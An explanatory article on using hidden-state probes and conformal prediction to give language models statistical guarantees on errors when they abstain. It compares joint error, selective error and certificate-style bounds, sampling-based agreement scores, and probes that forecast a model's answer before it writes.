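# Can probes of a language model's internal states guarantee that it abstains when it might be wrong?

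## Probes, abstention and three kinds of error guarantee

Selective prediction lets a predictive system decline some inputs so that it makes fewer mistakes on the rest. A large language model can do this by abstaining, which means withholding an answer when its confidence score falls below a threshold. The score may come from the model's output or from a probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. People can set the threshold by hand, but methods from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, and some older methods also provide a proven limit on errors without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. These limits apply to different quantities, and a system can satisfy one of them even when half of the answers it gives are wrong.

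### How often models guess

Most leading models abstain too little by default. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Correct answers raise a model's score, wrong answers lower it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were wrong, partial or not attempted. This is roughly how often a model that lacks the answer gives one anyway.

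In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks earlier, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Developers can evidently build models that guess much less. But none of these figures guarantees how a model will behave on the next thousand questions, and an operator who needs such a guarantee has to add something to the model from outside.

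### Reading confidence from hidden states

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, and passes it to the next layer. In a model with seven billion parameters, this vector typically has about 4,000 entries. The final layer's vector determines the probability of each possible next token.

A correctness probe tries to read from such a vector whether the model's answer is right. To train one, researchers collect questions with known answers, let the model answer them, grade each answer as right or wrong, and save the hidden state from a chosen layer and token. They then fit a classifier to the saved vectors and grades. The simplest choice is logistic regression, which makes the probe linear:

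p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct. The weights define one direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. A probe with thousands of weights, fitted to perhaps a few hundred graded answers, would otherwise memorise its training data, so the fitting procedure penalises large weights (regularisation). Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, for instance, fitted a regularised probe of this kind to hidden states from the middle layers of seven small open models. Each input was the average hidden state over the steps of a written solution, joined to the hidden state at the final answer.

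Running the probe takes almost no extra computation, since the model has already computed h. But it requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for a closed model such as GPT-6.2.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained one of the first probes for truthfulness in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, although an unsupervised method by Burns and colleagues came earlier. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and fed them to two models with about seven billion parameters each. Their probe was a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject.

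Average accuracy was 71% for one model and 83% for the other, where guessing would give 50%. For OPT-6.7b, the weaker of the two, the twentieth of 32 layers was the best of the five tried, and the last layer gave only 64%. A classifier of the same design trained on sentence vectors from BERT, a separate text encoder, reached 54%, so the wording of the sentences alone is unlikely to explain the results. Accuracy also varied by topic, with the twentieth-layer classifier scoring 81% on cities and 61% on animals.

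This experiment shows that hidden states carry information about whether a sentence is true. Despite the paper's title, it does not test lying. A correctness probe has a slightly different target, which is whether the model's own answer to a question is correct, and abstention depends on that target.

### Scores taken from the output

The alternatives to a probe use only the model's outputs. The most direct is sequence probability, which is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each token of its answer or, equivalently, the sum of their logarithms. This score is lower for longer answers and for answers with rarer words, whether or not they are true. Azaria and Mitchell made this point in favour of their classifier and argued that sentence probabilities need at least some normalisation before they are much use for judging truth. The usual fix is to divide the summed logarithms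 by the number of tokens. The problem mostly disappears for multiple-choice questions, because the score can be the probability of the chosen option.

Another approach asks the same question several times, with randomness switched on, and counts how often the answers agree. Suppose that six of ten samples give one answer, three give another and one gives a third. Agreement is then 60%. Entropy over meanings, or semantic entropy, uses the whole distribution instead of the largest share. A second model sorts the samples into groups that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "the capital of France" count together, and the score is the entropy of the group shares:

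−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Ten samples with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.3. Both scoring methods multiply the compute needed for an answer by the number of samples, and both miss errors that the model repeats across samples.

Finally, one can ask the model for its confidence as a percentage, or for a yes-or-no judgement on its own answer. This worked poorly with the models of 2023, when Azaria and Mitchell got no more than 52% accuracy by asking directly whether a sentence was true. Those models were small and are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

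Researchers mostly compare scores using AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, an operator can't determine from it where to put the threshold or what error rate to expect above it.

### Counting errors when some questions go unanswered

Research on abstention long predates language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed pattern recognition systems with a "reject option" and showed that, if the class probabilities are known, the best rule is to reject whenever the highest one falls below a fixed level. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) developed the theory for classifiers that learn from data, calling it selective classification. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) extended it to deep neural networks, with a threshold that came with a bound on the error.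 Work on language models uses the same set-up. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, describe it as a pair of functions, one that produces the answer and one that decides whether to give it.

Write s for the confidence score of an answer and λ for the threshold, and let the system answer when s ≥ λ. Then:

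answer rate: C(λ) = P(s ≥ λ)

selective error: R(λ) = P(wrong | s ≥ λ)

joint error: J(λ) = P(wrong and s ≥ λ) = C(λ) × R(λ)

The answer rate is the share of questions answered. Much of the literature calls it coverage, a word that means something else in conformal prediction. Selective error is the share of given answers that are wrong, which is the error rate a user experiences. Joint error is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, counting abstentions as harmless. Base error is the error rate when the system answers every question.

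The Artificial Analysis figures show how far these numbers can diverge. The firm's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate determine the third. The table includes missing values calculated from the ones the firm published. Partial answers are not counted as answers given.

| Model | Correct | Wrong (joint error) | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given (selective error) |
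|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | about 57% | about 13% |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, is more likely than Opus 5.5 to guess when it doesn't know the answer, but a smaller share of its answers is wrong because it knows the answer more often. A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing very little. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

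Joint and selective error respond differently to a higher threshold, which matters a great deal for the mathematics. Raising the threshold can only remove answers, so joint error never increases, but selective error can. Suppose one of ten answers is wrong and it has the highest score. Selective error is 10% when all ten answers pass the threshold and 100% when only the top one does.

### Set coverage from split conformal prediction

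The best-known distribution-free guarantee concerns sets of answers. Split conformal prediction uses a model, a score for how badly a candidate answer fits a question, and a calibration set of n labelled questions not used in training. It computes the score of the correct answer to each calibration question and ranks these scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The prediction set for a new question contains every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

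With 199 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 190th lowest score. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, the misfit score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It is therefore among the lowest 190 with probability 190/200, or 95%, and ties can only raise that probability. This argument proves the set-coverage guarantee, which is that the prediction set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

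A natural way to turn this into abstention is to answer only when the set holds exactly one answer. The coverage guarantee still holds across all questions, but it doesn't limit the error rate among the questions the system answers. Suppose that for 800 of 1,000 questions the prediction set holds two answers, one of them true, so the system abstains. The other 200 sets hold one answer each, and half of those answers are wrong. The sets contain the truth for 800 + 100 = 900 questions, which is the promised 90% coverage for α = 0.10, but the selective error is 50%.

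The calibration is working correctly here. Set coverage is an average over all questions, so 800 successes hidden from the user offset the failures among the 200 answers shown. The guarantee does limit joint error, which is the share of all questions that get a wrong single answer. Every wrong single answer is also a miss by the prediction set, so this share is at most α. In the example it is exactly 10%.

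### Expected joint error from conformal risk control

Conformal risk control reaches joint error directly, without prediction sets. It generalises the conformal argument from "the set misses the truth" to any loss between 0 and 1 that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, used it to flag doubtful sentences in medical summaries, where the loss was 1 if an unsupported sentence escaped without a flag. For n calibration items, their rule takes the setting with the fewest flags that satisfies

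n/(n + 1) × (average calibration loss) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

For abstention, let the loss be 1 when the system answers and is wrong, and 0 when it is right or abstains. If k calibration questions end in a wrong answer at threshold λ, the average loss is k/n and the condition becomes

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The operator picks the lowest threshold that meets this condition. The added 1 counts the new question as an error, as a precaution, because its label is unknown. To see why this is enough, suppose someone knew all n + 1 labels and chose the lowest threshold that gave at most α(n + 1) wrong answers. The new question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of getting a wrong answer at that threshold is at most α. Because the real rule always counts the new question as an error, its threshold is never lower than this one, and a higher threshold cannot increase joint error.

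With 199 calibration questions and α = 0.05, the requirement is (k + 1)/200 ≤ 0.05, which allows at most nine answered errors. Suppose the system answers 80 of the 199 questions at the threshold with nine errors. Its selective error is then 9/80, or 11%, more than twice α. If it answered only 20, the selective error would be 45% and the guarantee would still hold. In general, a limit of α on joint error implies a limit of α/C on selective error, where C is the answer rate. At an answer rate of 40%, a 5% limit on joint error becomes a 12.5% limit on selective error, and this limit loosens as the system abstains more.

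The guarantee is also loose in a second way, because it limits only the expected joint error. The limit holds on average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, but an operator draws only one. In the example, if scores have no ties and the model makes plenty of errors before it can abstain, the binomial distribution implies that about 46% of calibration sets produce a threshold whose true joint error exceeds 5%, usually by a small amount. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure that the operator's particular threshold keeps joint error below 5%.

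### A limit on selective error with a stated failure probability

The strongest of the three promises limits the quantity users care about and says how often calibration may go wrong. Balaji calls a procedure (α, δ)-valid if the threshold it returns satisfies

P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The outer probability is taken over random draws of the calibration set. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, at least 90% of calibration sets must lead to a threshold whose true selective error is 5% or less. A threshold with such a bound is a certificate. The procedure may also return no threshold, in which case the system abstains on everything and the selective error counts as zero.

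Conformal risk control cannot provide this directly, because its proof assumes a loss that never rises with the threshold, and selective error can rise, as the ten-answer example shows. The usual method, which is older, fixes a threshold, counts the m calibration questions above it and the e errors among them, and computes the Clopper-Pearson upper limit. This limit is the highest true error rate at which the probability of e or fewer errors in m answers is still at least δ, and it equals the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta(e + 1, m − e) distribution. The threshold passes if the limit is at most α.

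For the 80 answers with nine errors and δ = 0.10, the upper limit on the error rate among answers is about 17%, even though the same calibration data satisfy conformal risk control at 5%. This limit holds only for a threshold chosen in advance. An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes is more likely to pass by luck, so each test must be stricter. Balaji tests up to 20 thresholds and divides δ among them, which would raise the limit in this example to about 23%. Tight targets therefore require far more labelled questions than the conformal risk control rule does.

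The difference between a limit on expected loss and a limit with a stated failure probability also appears in practice. Bedi and colleagues tested both kinds at α = 0.15 on five sets of medical documents. The controller that limited expected loss had average losses between 5.7% and 12.8% on held-out documents. The other controller, which limited omissions from the summaries with 95% confidence, had losses between 2.0% and 10.4%. The comparison is rough because the two controllers addressed different errors, but Bedi and colleagues attribute the wide margin below α on omissions to the stricter guarantee.

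A method's name doesn't reliably indicate which guarantee it provides. Salem and colleagues, for example, use "conformal risk control" for a procedure that computes Clopper-Pearson limits on selective error with confidence 1 − δ. This procedure is a certificate in the sense used here, but a reader going by the name would expect the weaker limit on joint error.

### Why the guarantee holds for any score

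All these arguments assume that the questions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Nothing then distinguishes the new question from the calibration questions except that it came last. For example, cards drawn from a shuffled deck without replacement are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent. Independent draws from one fixed source are always exchangeable, so exchangeability is the weaker requirement. Split conformal prediction and conformal risk control need only exchangeability. Balaji's proof for the Clopper-Pearson certificate uses independent draws, since it relies on the number of errors following a binomial distribution. A guarantee is called distribution-free if it assumes nothing about the data beyond exchangeability or independent draws from one fixed source.

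Neither assumption is about the score. Suppose a developer trains a probe, freezes it, and only then draws the calibration questions. The frozen probe is a fixed function that turns each question and answer into a number, and applying any fixed function to exchangeable questions gives exchangeable numbers. The new question's place in the ranking is still equally likely to be any of the n + 1, and the error count above a preset threshold is still binomial. The proofs hold even if the probe is badly trained, its "probabilities" are nowhere near the true ones, or it ranks wrong answers above right ones.

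The probe must be final before calibration begins. If a developer also trains it on the calibration questions, it will rank those questions better than any others, errors will look too rare during calibration, and the guarantee will no longer hold. Choosing the best of several layers by its calibration results causes a milder form of the same problem. Balaji therefore used separate problems for training, calibration and testing. Each model had written several solutions per problem, and because solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, each calibration run included only one per problem. Medical records raise a similar difficulty. Bedi and colleagues split their data at random by document, so the same patient may appear on both sides of the split. They searched for likely repeats and found that at most 1.2% of documents were affected. Removing these documents changed the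 test error by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

A "valid" guarantee is limited in two ways. First, errors are defined by whoever graded the calibration set. In the medical study, the grader was another language model, GPT-5, whose labels for omissions agreed with clinicians somewhat less well than clinicians agreed with one another (F1 scores, which measure overlap, were 0.80 against 0.85 on one dataset and 0.66 against 0.72 on another). Second, the guarantee is an average over the whole mix of questions, so a system can meet it while being reliable on common easy questions and poor on rare hard ones. The guarantee also no longer holds when the mix changes after calibration. Salem and colleagues found that, under a moderate change in the composition of groups, a single global threshold exceeded the error budget for at least one group in 47% of trials.

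The guarantee is equally valid with a bad probe, but a good probe lets the system answer more questions. Suppose a model is wrong on 30% of questions and the limit on joint error is 5%, ignoring sampling noise. If the score is a random number, the answers above any threshold are wrong 30% of the time, so the system can answer only one question in six before reaching the limit. With a perfect score, it can answer all the questions it gets right and a few of the others, 75% in total. A 5% limit on selective error widens the gap. With the random score, no threshold meets the limit, so the system abstains on everything unless it gets a lucky calibration sample. With the perfect score, it answers about 74% of questions.

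When Bedi and colleagues swapped the model that scores the sentences, they likewise found that the choice of scorer changed how many sentences clinicians had to review to reach the target but did not affect risk control. The direct evidence for probes comes from Balaji's seven models. With the same certificate and calibration questions, and the target set at the model's own base error, the probe on hidden states accepted two to three times as many solutions as scores built from token probabilities or other features that a person can inspect.

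## A guarantee without internal states: abstaining when sampled answers disagree

The guarantees hold for any score, so an operator can get a guarantee without looking inside the model. A probe is therefore worth using only if, compared with the best score available from outputs alone, it lets the model answer more questions under the same limit or needs less compute. The usual comparison is with agreement among repeated answers.

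### Turning agreement into a threshold

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, using Google's Gemini Pro, a model now several generations old. For each question, the model writes a greedy answer (its output with randomness switched off), which the user sees if the system doesn't abstain. It then writes ten alternative answers with high randomness. The same model is shown the question and the greedy answer with one alternative at a time, and rates how similar the two answers are from 0 to 10. The match count is the number of alternatives rated above a fixed cut-off.

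A variant that uses less compute lists all ten alternatives in one prompt and has the model count how many agree with the greedy answer. The score, called the expected match count, is the average of the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.7 and "6" a probability of 0.3, the score is 8.1. Fractional scores allow finer thresholds, but this variant needs token probabilities, which the plain match count doesn't.

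Conformal risk control then sets the threshold, so the guarantee limits expected joint error. The paper's "hallucination rate" is a share of all questions, including those the system declined to answer.

The tests used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset with short answers, and 4,000 from Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have been somewhere. Gemini Pro often answered the puzzles at length, which made its answers hard to grade. On 100 hand-checked examples, two measures of word overlap made 13 and 45 mistakes, so the researchers had Gemini Pro grade the answers itself, and it made 4 mistakes. By their own calculation, the measured error rate on Temporal Sequences could still be up to five percentage points too low, which is as large as the stricter error limit they tested there.

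The table gives the results for the largest calibration sets, which had 3,200 questions for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. The last column is average joint error divided by average answer rate.

| Dataset and limit | Score | Joint error | Abstained | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Match count | 1.5% | 41% | 3% |
| | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33% | 5% |
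| | Sequence probability | 3.8% | 61% | 10% |
| Temporal Sequences, 10% | Match count | 6.5% | 11% | 7% |
| | Expected match count | 8.2% | 12% | 9% |
| | Sequence probability | 8.4% | 22% | 11% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Match count | 0% | 100% | none given |
| | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65% | 20% |
| | Sequence probability | 6.2% | 54% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, 20% | Match count | 13.4% | 14% | 16% |
| | Expected match count | 14.2% | 12% | 16% |
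| | Sequence probability | 14.3% | 37% | 23% |

Agreement is clearly the better score for long answers, but results for short answers are mixed. At the 10% limit on TriviaQA, the system using the expected match count met its guarantee by abstaining on two thirds of the questions, yet one in five of its remaining answers was wrong. Gemini Pro's base error rate on these questions was also close to 20%, so abstaining did not make the answers users received more reliable.

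The match count did even worse, abstaining on every question. Judging by the published averages, all ten alternatives agreed with the greedy answer on about 81% of questions, and the answers were unanimous but wrong on about 12% of all questions. No threshold can be stricter than unanimity, so the match count could not answer questions without exceeding the 10% limit. The expected match count can still rank unanimous answers, but its ranking evidently had little to do with which were correct.

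With 10 or 15 calibration questions and a 5% limit, conformal risk control abstained on everything, because the added term 1/(n + 1) exceeds 5%. A naive rule, which takes the lowest threshold whose calibration error is within the limit, kept answering. With 10 calibration questions and the expected match count, its joint error on Temporal Sequences averaged 7.9%, above the limit.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tried variants that limit joint error with 95% confidence, and found little difference on large calibration sets. But their small-sample figures for these variants look wrong. Even with no errors on ten calibration questions, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is 26%, so a variant held to a 10% limit should never answer, yet one still answered about 80% of questions.

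Later work relaxed parts of the set-up. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) showed how to choose the abstention threshold and the cut-off for a correct match together, from one calibration set. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) dropped the fixed calibration set and instead kept adjusting the threshold during use, based on partial and possibly hostile feedback. It aimed to control selective error.

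### Conformal selection

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) takes a batch of new answers and accepts some of them to show the user. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among those accepted. "Alignment" here means only that an output meets a chosen standard, such as being correct.

The method first gives each new answer a p-value, a measure of how unusual its score would be for a wrong answer:

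p = (1 + w) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration questions, and w is the number of wrong answers to them that scored at least as high as the new answer. A small p-value means that few wrong calibration answers scored this high. Under exchangeability, the probability that a new answer is wrong and has a p-value of t or less is at most t.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard tool for testing many hypotheses at once, then decides how small is small enough. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and compares the one in position k with αk/m. Take 99 calibration questions, five new answers and α = 0.20:

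| New answer | Known errors scoring as high (w) | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B | 8 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| C | 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| D | 17 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| E | 59 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The procedure finds the last row whose p-value is within its limit, which is C, and accepts that answer and every one above it. This includes B, even though its p-value is over its own limit. This is reasonable because C's p-value can be read as an estimate that 11% of all questions would get a wrong answer at this threshold. In a batch of five, that is 0.55 errors, or 18% of the three accepted answers. Lowering the threshold to include D would raise the estimate to 0.9 errors among four answers, or 22.5%.

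If the batch contains one question, the limit is α and the rule becomes (w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. This is the same rule as conformal risk control, and it would accept D. The false discovery rate of a one-question batch is also the same as its joint error. The method can account for the number of answers given only when it is applied to many new questions together.

This guarantee falls between the limit on joint error and a certificate. It limits the error rate among the answers given, but only on average over calibration sets and batches, with no stated failure probability. A batch with no accepted answers counts as having an error rate of zero, so if the method accepts nothing in half of all batches, the error rate in the others can average 2α. Because no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), the method often accepts nothing when there are few labels.

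Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 TriviaQA questions with two 13-billion-parameter models, OPT and Llama 2. They sampled 20 answers per question and computed many measures of agreement, including semantic entropy, along with the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. They combined these into one score with a logistic regression, which works much like a correctness probe except that its inputs come from the model's output instead of its internal states.

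The false discovery rate, averaged over 500 runs, stayed within the target. At a 5% target, the method accepted half of Llama 2's correct answers but almost none of OPT's, whose base error rate was about 50%. Trusting the models' own probability estimates, so that a 5% target meant accepting answers rated at least 95% likely to be true, pushed the false discovery rate above the target and accepted fewer correct answers. About 500 labelled questions were enough for good results, with 150 used for calibration and the rest for tuning and training. However, the grading was lenient, because an answer counted as correct if its word overlap with the reference reached 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

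### Certificates for agreement scores

Other researchers have returned to the Clopper-Pearson limit on selective error. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) reported that their method, *COIN*, retained more correct answers than Conformal Alignment at the same target. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, tested a similar method on seven open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Their guarantee is a certificate, not a form of conformal selection as the title might suggest. The method scores each question by the semantic entropy of ten sampled answers. They repeated the experiment 100 times, each time splitting every dataset evenly into calibration and test questions.

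At a 5% limit on TriviaQA, the method answered 72% of questions with Llama-3.1-8B, with a selective error of 4.2%. It answered only 62% with Qwen2.5-14B, although that model's base error was lower (8.8% against 11.5%), so the quality of the ranking mattered as well as the model's accuracy. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the method found no threshold in 34 of the 100 splits and answered an average of 24% of questions in the rest. Relaxing the limit to 10% raised answer rates to between 52% and nearly 100%. The choice of formula also mattered, because with Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder upper bound, the method found no 5% threshold in any split for six of the seven models.

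These answer rates are a useful benchmark for probes, but the proof doesn't cover the procedure that produced them. The theorem requires thresholds fixed in advance, with δ divided among them as in Balaji's tests. The published algorithm tests every calibration score as a threshold at the full δ and keeps the loosest one that passes. Dong and Shinnou justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which can use the full δ for each test because it tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their algorithm continues after a failure. Average errors mostly stayed below the target, but the tables don't show how often a threshold's error exceeded it.

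On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, Vicuna-13B passed the 5% test in only 14 of 100 splits, and the average selective error in those splits was 5.5%. When a model can barely meet the limit, the calibration sets that let it pass tend to be ones where it makes unusually few errors by chance. Even a valid certificate limits only how often calibration issues a bad threshold across all calibration sets, not the share of issued thresholds that are bad.

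Choosing the loosest threshold that looks safe can also fail with a newer method, linear expectation constraints, which aims to control selective error on average and so needs a smaller safety margin than a certificate. The method adds 1 − α to a running total for each accepted error, subtracts α for each accepted correct answer, and takes the loosest threshold where the total is −1 or less. The total can rise and fall many times as the threshold loosens, so the rule may pick a threshold where the total is low by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact case in which the true error rate exceeds the target. The paper's fix is to certify one safe threshold on separate data and then allow a limited number of steps beyond it. This gained useful extra answers on three datasets,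 but few where the safe threshold had little margin.

### What sampling costs

The match count takes 21 calls to the model (11 to write answers and ten to compare them) and the expected match count takes 12, while a plain answer takes one. The operator pays for the extra computation. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that many systems generate several responses anyway, and the samples can run in parallel, so users may not wait much longer.

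*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) compares sampling with a probe for predicting the next number in a series. A model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations per token, or 70 billion for one five-digit sample. The probe, a small neural network in two parts, needs about 34 million. When timed, generating a single sample took roughly 47 times as long as running the whole probe pipeline, including computing the hidden states. Ordinary answers are usually longer than five tokens, which would widen the gap. A linear probe is also smaller than the network used here.

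Estimates of agreement that need less compute narrow the difference but don't eliminate it. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer generations on average for the same performance, so about six samples would perform as well as ten. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes a method that computes a score from one backward pass through the model, without sampling. It ran 46 to 107 times faster than the sampling methods it was compared with.

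However, sampling works on closed models and needs labelled questions only for calibration, whereas a correctness probe needs additional ones for training. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) offers a compromise, a linear probe that predicts from hidden states whether semantic entropy would be high. The probe's training labels come from sampling, so nobody has to grade answers to train it, and once trained it needs no samples.

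### Errors the model repeats

Sampling more answers cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge this, and their TriviaQA results include wrong answers on which all the samples agreed. Calibration counts such errors, so the guarantee still holds, but the system may have to abstain on most or all questions to meet it. A probe trained to predict semantic entropy has the same problem, since even a perfect one would predict low entropy for a repeated mistake.

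*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong greedy answer with the same meaning as all 15 further samples. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If this trend continues in even larger models, checking for agreement will miss a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

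Semantic entropy did about as well as chance or worse at separating self-consistent errors from correct answers. This is nearly true by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agree. The result for hidden-state probes is more informative. Trained on questions from the same dataset, they still reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86, though they too did better on inconsistent errors. Self-consistent errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

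## Probes that predict the model's behaviour before it answers

A probe can work before the model answers, because the model computes a hidden state for every prompt token before it writes anything. Sampling methods, by contrast, need the model to answer the same question many times. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) uses the hidden state of the last prompt token to forecast what the model will do, such as which option it will choose or whether it will decline to answer. The system acts on a forecast only when the probe's confidence passes a calibrated threshold.

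The researchers ran most of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters and 32 layers. They prompted it to write an explanation before each answer, saved the output of layer 18 at the last prompt token, and trained a linear classifier (the probe) on that output to predict the model's eventual answer. For example, one question asks whether the cells called osteoclasts deposit bone or resorb it. The model writes two sentences about osteoclasts and then picks option B, and the probe has to predict "B" before the model writes either sentence. Training labels are easy to collect because a script can read the chosen option from the output, and nobody has to check whether it is right. Fewer than 1,000 training examples were often enough.

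### Skipping the explanation

When the probe is confident, the system returns its forecast as the answer and the model writes nothing. Otherwise the model explains and answers as usual. Ashok and May tested this on 27 text classification datasets covering multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxic comments and fact-checking. The number of forward passes (one for each token the model writes) fell by 65% on average, but by only 4.7% on the dataset with the smallest reduction. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average, and the worst loss was 1.34 points.

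Accuracy could rise even when the system replaces the model's reasoned answer with a guess at what that answer would be. Ashok and May found that the probe's wrong forecasts tended to fall on questions the model was also likely to get wrong. If a question has only two possible answers and the model would have chosen the wrong one, a probe that mispredicts the model gives the right answer. Suppose the probe answers 650 of 1,000 such questions and mispredicts the model on 65 of them. If the model would have been right on 35 of those 65 and wrong on 30, the system loses 35 correct answers and gains 30, which lowers accuracy across the 1,000 questions by half a percentage point.

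The 65% saving is relative to a model that always writes its full explanation. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) compared a learned stopping rule for reasoning models with a tougher baseline, which cuts every question off after the same number of tokens. Each method could lose at most 5% of questions, where a lost question is one the model would have answered correctly with full reasoning but did not when stopped early. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the fixed cut-off saved 20.5% of tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7%. The learned rule used the model's provisional answers instead of its hidden states, so the result doesn't transfer directly to Ashok and May's probe, but it shows that a crude method can sometimes achieve most of the saving of a learned one.

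### Forecasting whether the model will abstain

Ashok and May tested abstention on two datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to reason about a question before answering or declining. The probe confidently predicted that decision for 44% of questions in one dataset, SelfAware, and for just over 15% in the other, KnownUnknown. It also made confident predictions for 83% of WildJailbreak, a collection of harmless and malicious requests. On all three datasets, more than 90% of the confident predictions were right.

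The probe made confident predictions less often for other behaviour, on only about 4% of questions when predicting whether the model would express low confidence or write an answer to which the model assigned low probability. Longer outputs were also slightly harder to predict.

An operator can use such forecasts to save computation or to route a question elsewhere before the model starts writing. They don't improve the model's decision to abstain, because the probe learned to predict that decision. If a model guesses when it should decline, an accurate probe will forecast the guess.

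### An observed accuracy of 90% is not a bound

Ashok and May say that their probes make a prediction only when there is a provable guarantee on its error. The abstract of the published version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* likewise offers "provable bounds". Their background section describes split conformal prediction and its formula for the threshold, but the experiments used a different rule. It takes the lowest threshold q for which

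(correct validation forecasts with confidence ≥ q) / (all validation forecasts with confidence ≥ q) ≥ 0.9

This is the accuracy observed on one sample, with no allowance for chance variation. The change of rule also reverses the meaning of α, from a miss rate in the conformal formula to a required accuracy in the rule. With the experiments' α of 0.9, the stated conformal guarantee would be an accuracy of at least 10%. Proper split conformal calibration would not have been enough either, because prediction sets can contain the correct answer 90% of the time while half of the answers given are wrong.

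Suppose the validation data produce these counts:

| Confidence threshold | Forecasts made | Wrong | Observed accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 1 | 97.5% | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 3 | 96% | 0.04 |
| 0.85 | 120 | 8 | 93% | 0.14 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 15 | 90% | 0.57 |

Ashok and May's rule would choose 0.80. But if the true accuracy at a threshold were 88%, at least 90% of 150 forecasts would still be correct about 27% of the time. With δ = 0.10, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the error rate for 15 errors in 150 is about 14%, so these data support a claim of at least 86% accuracy, and only if someone had picked the threshold in advance.

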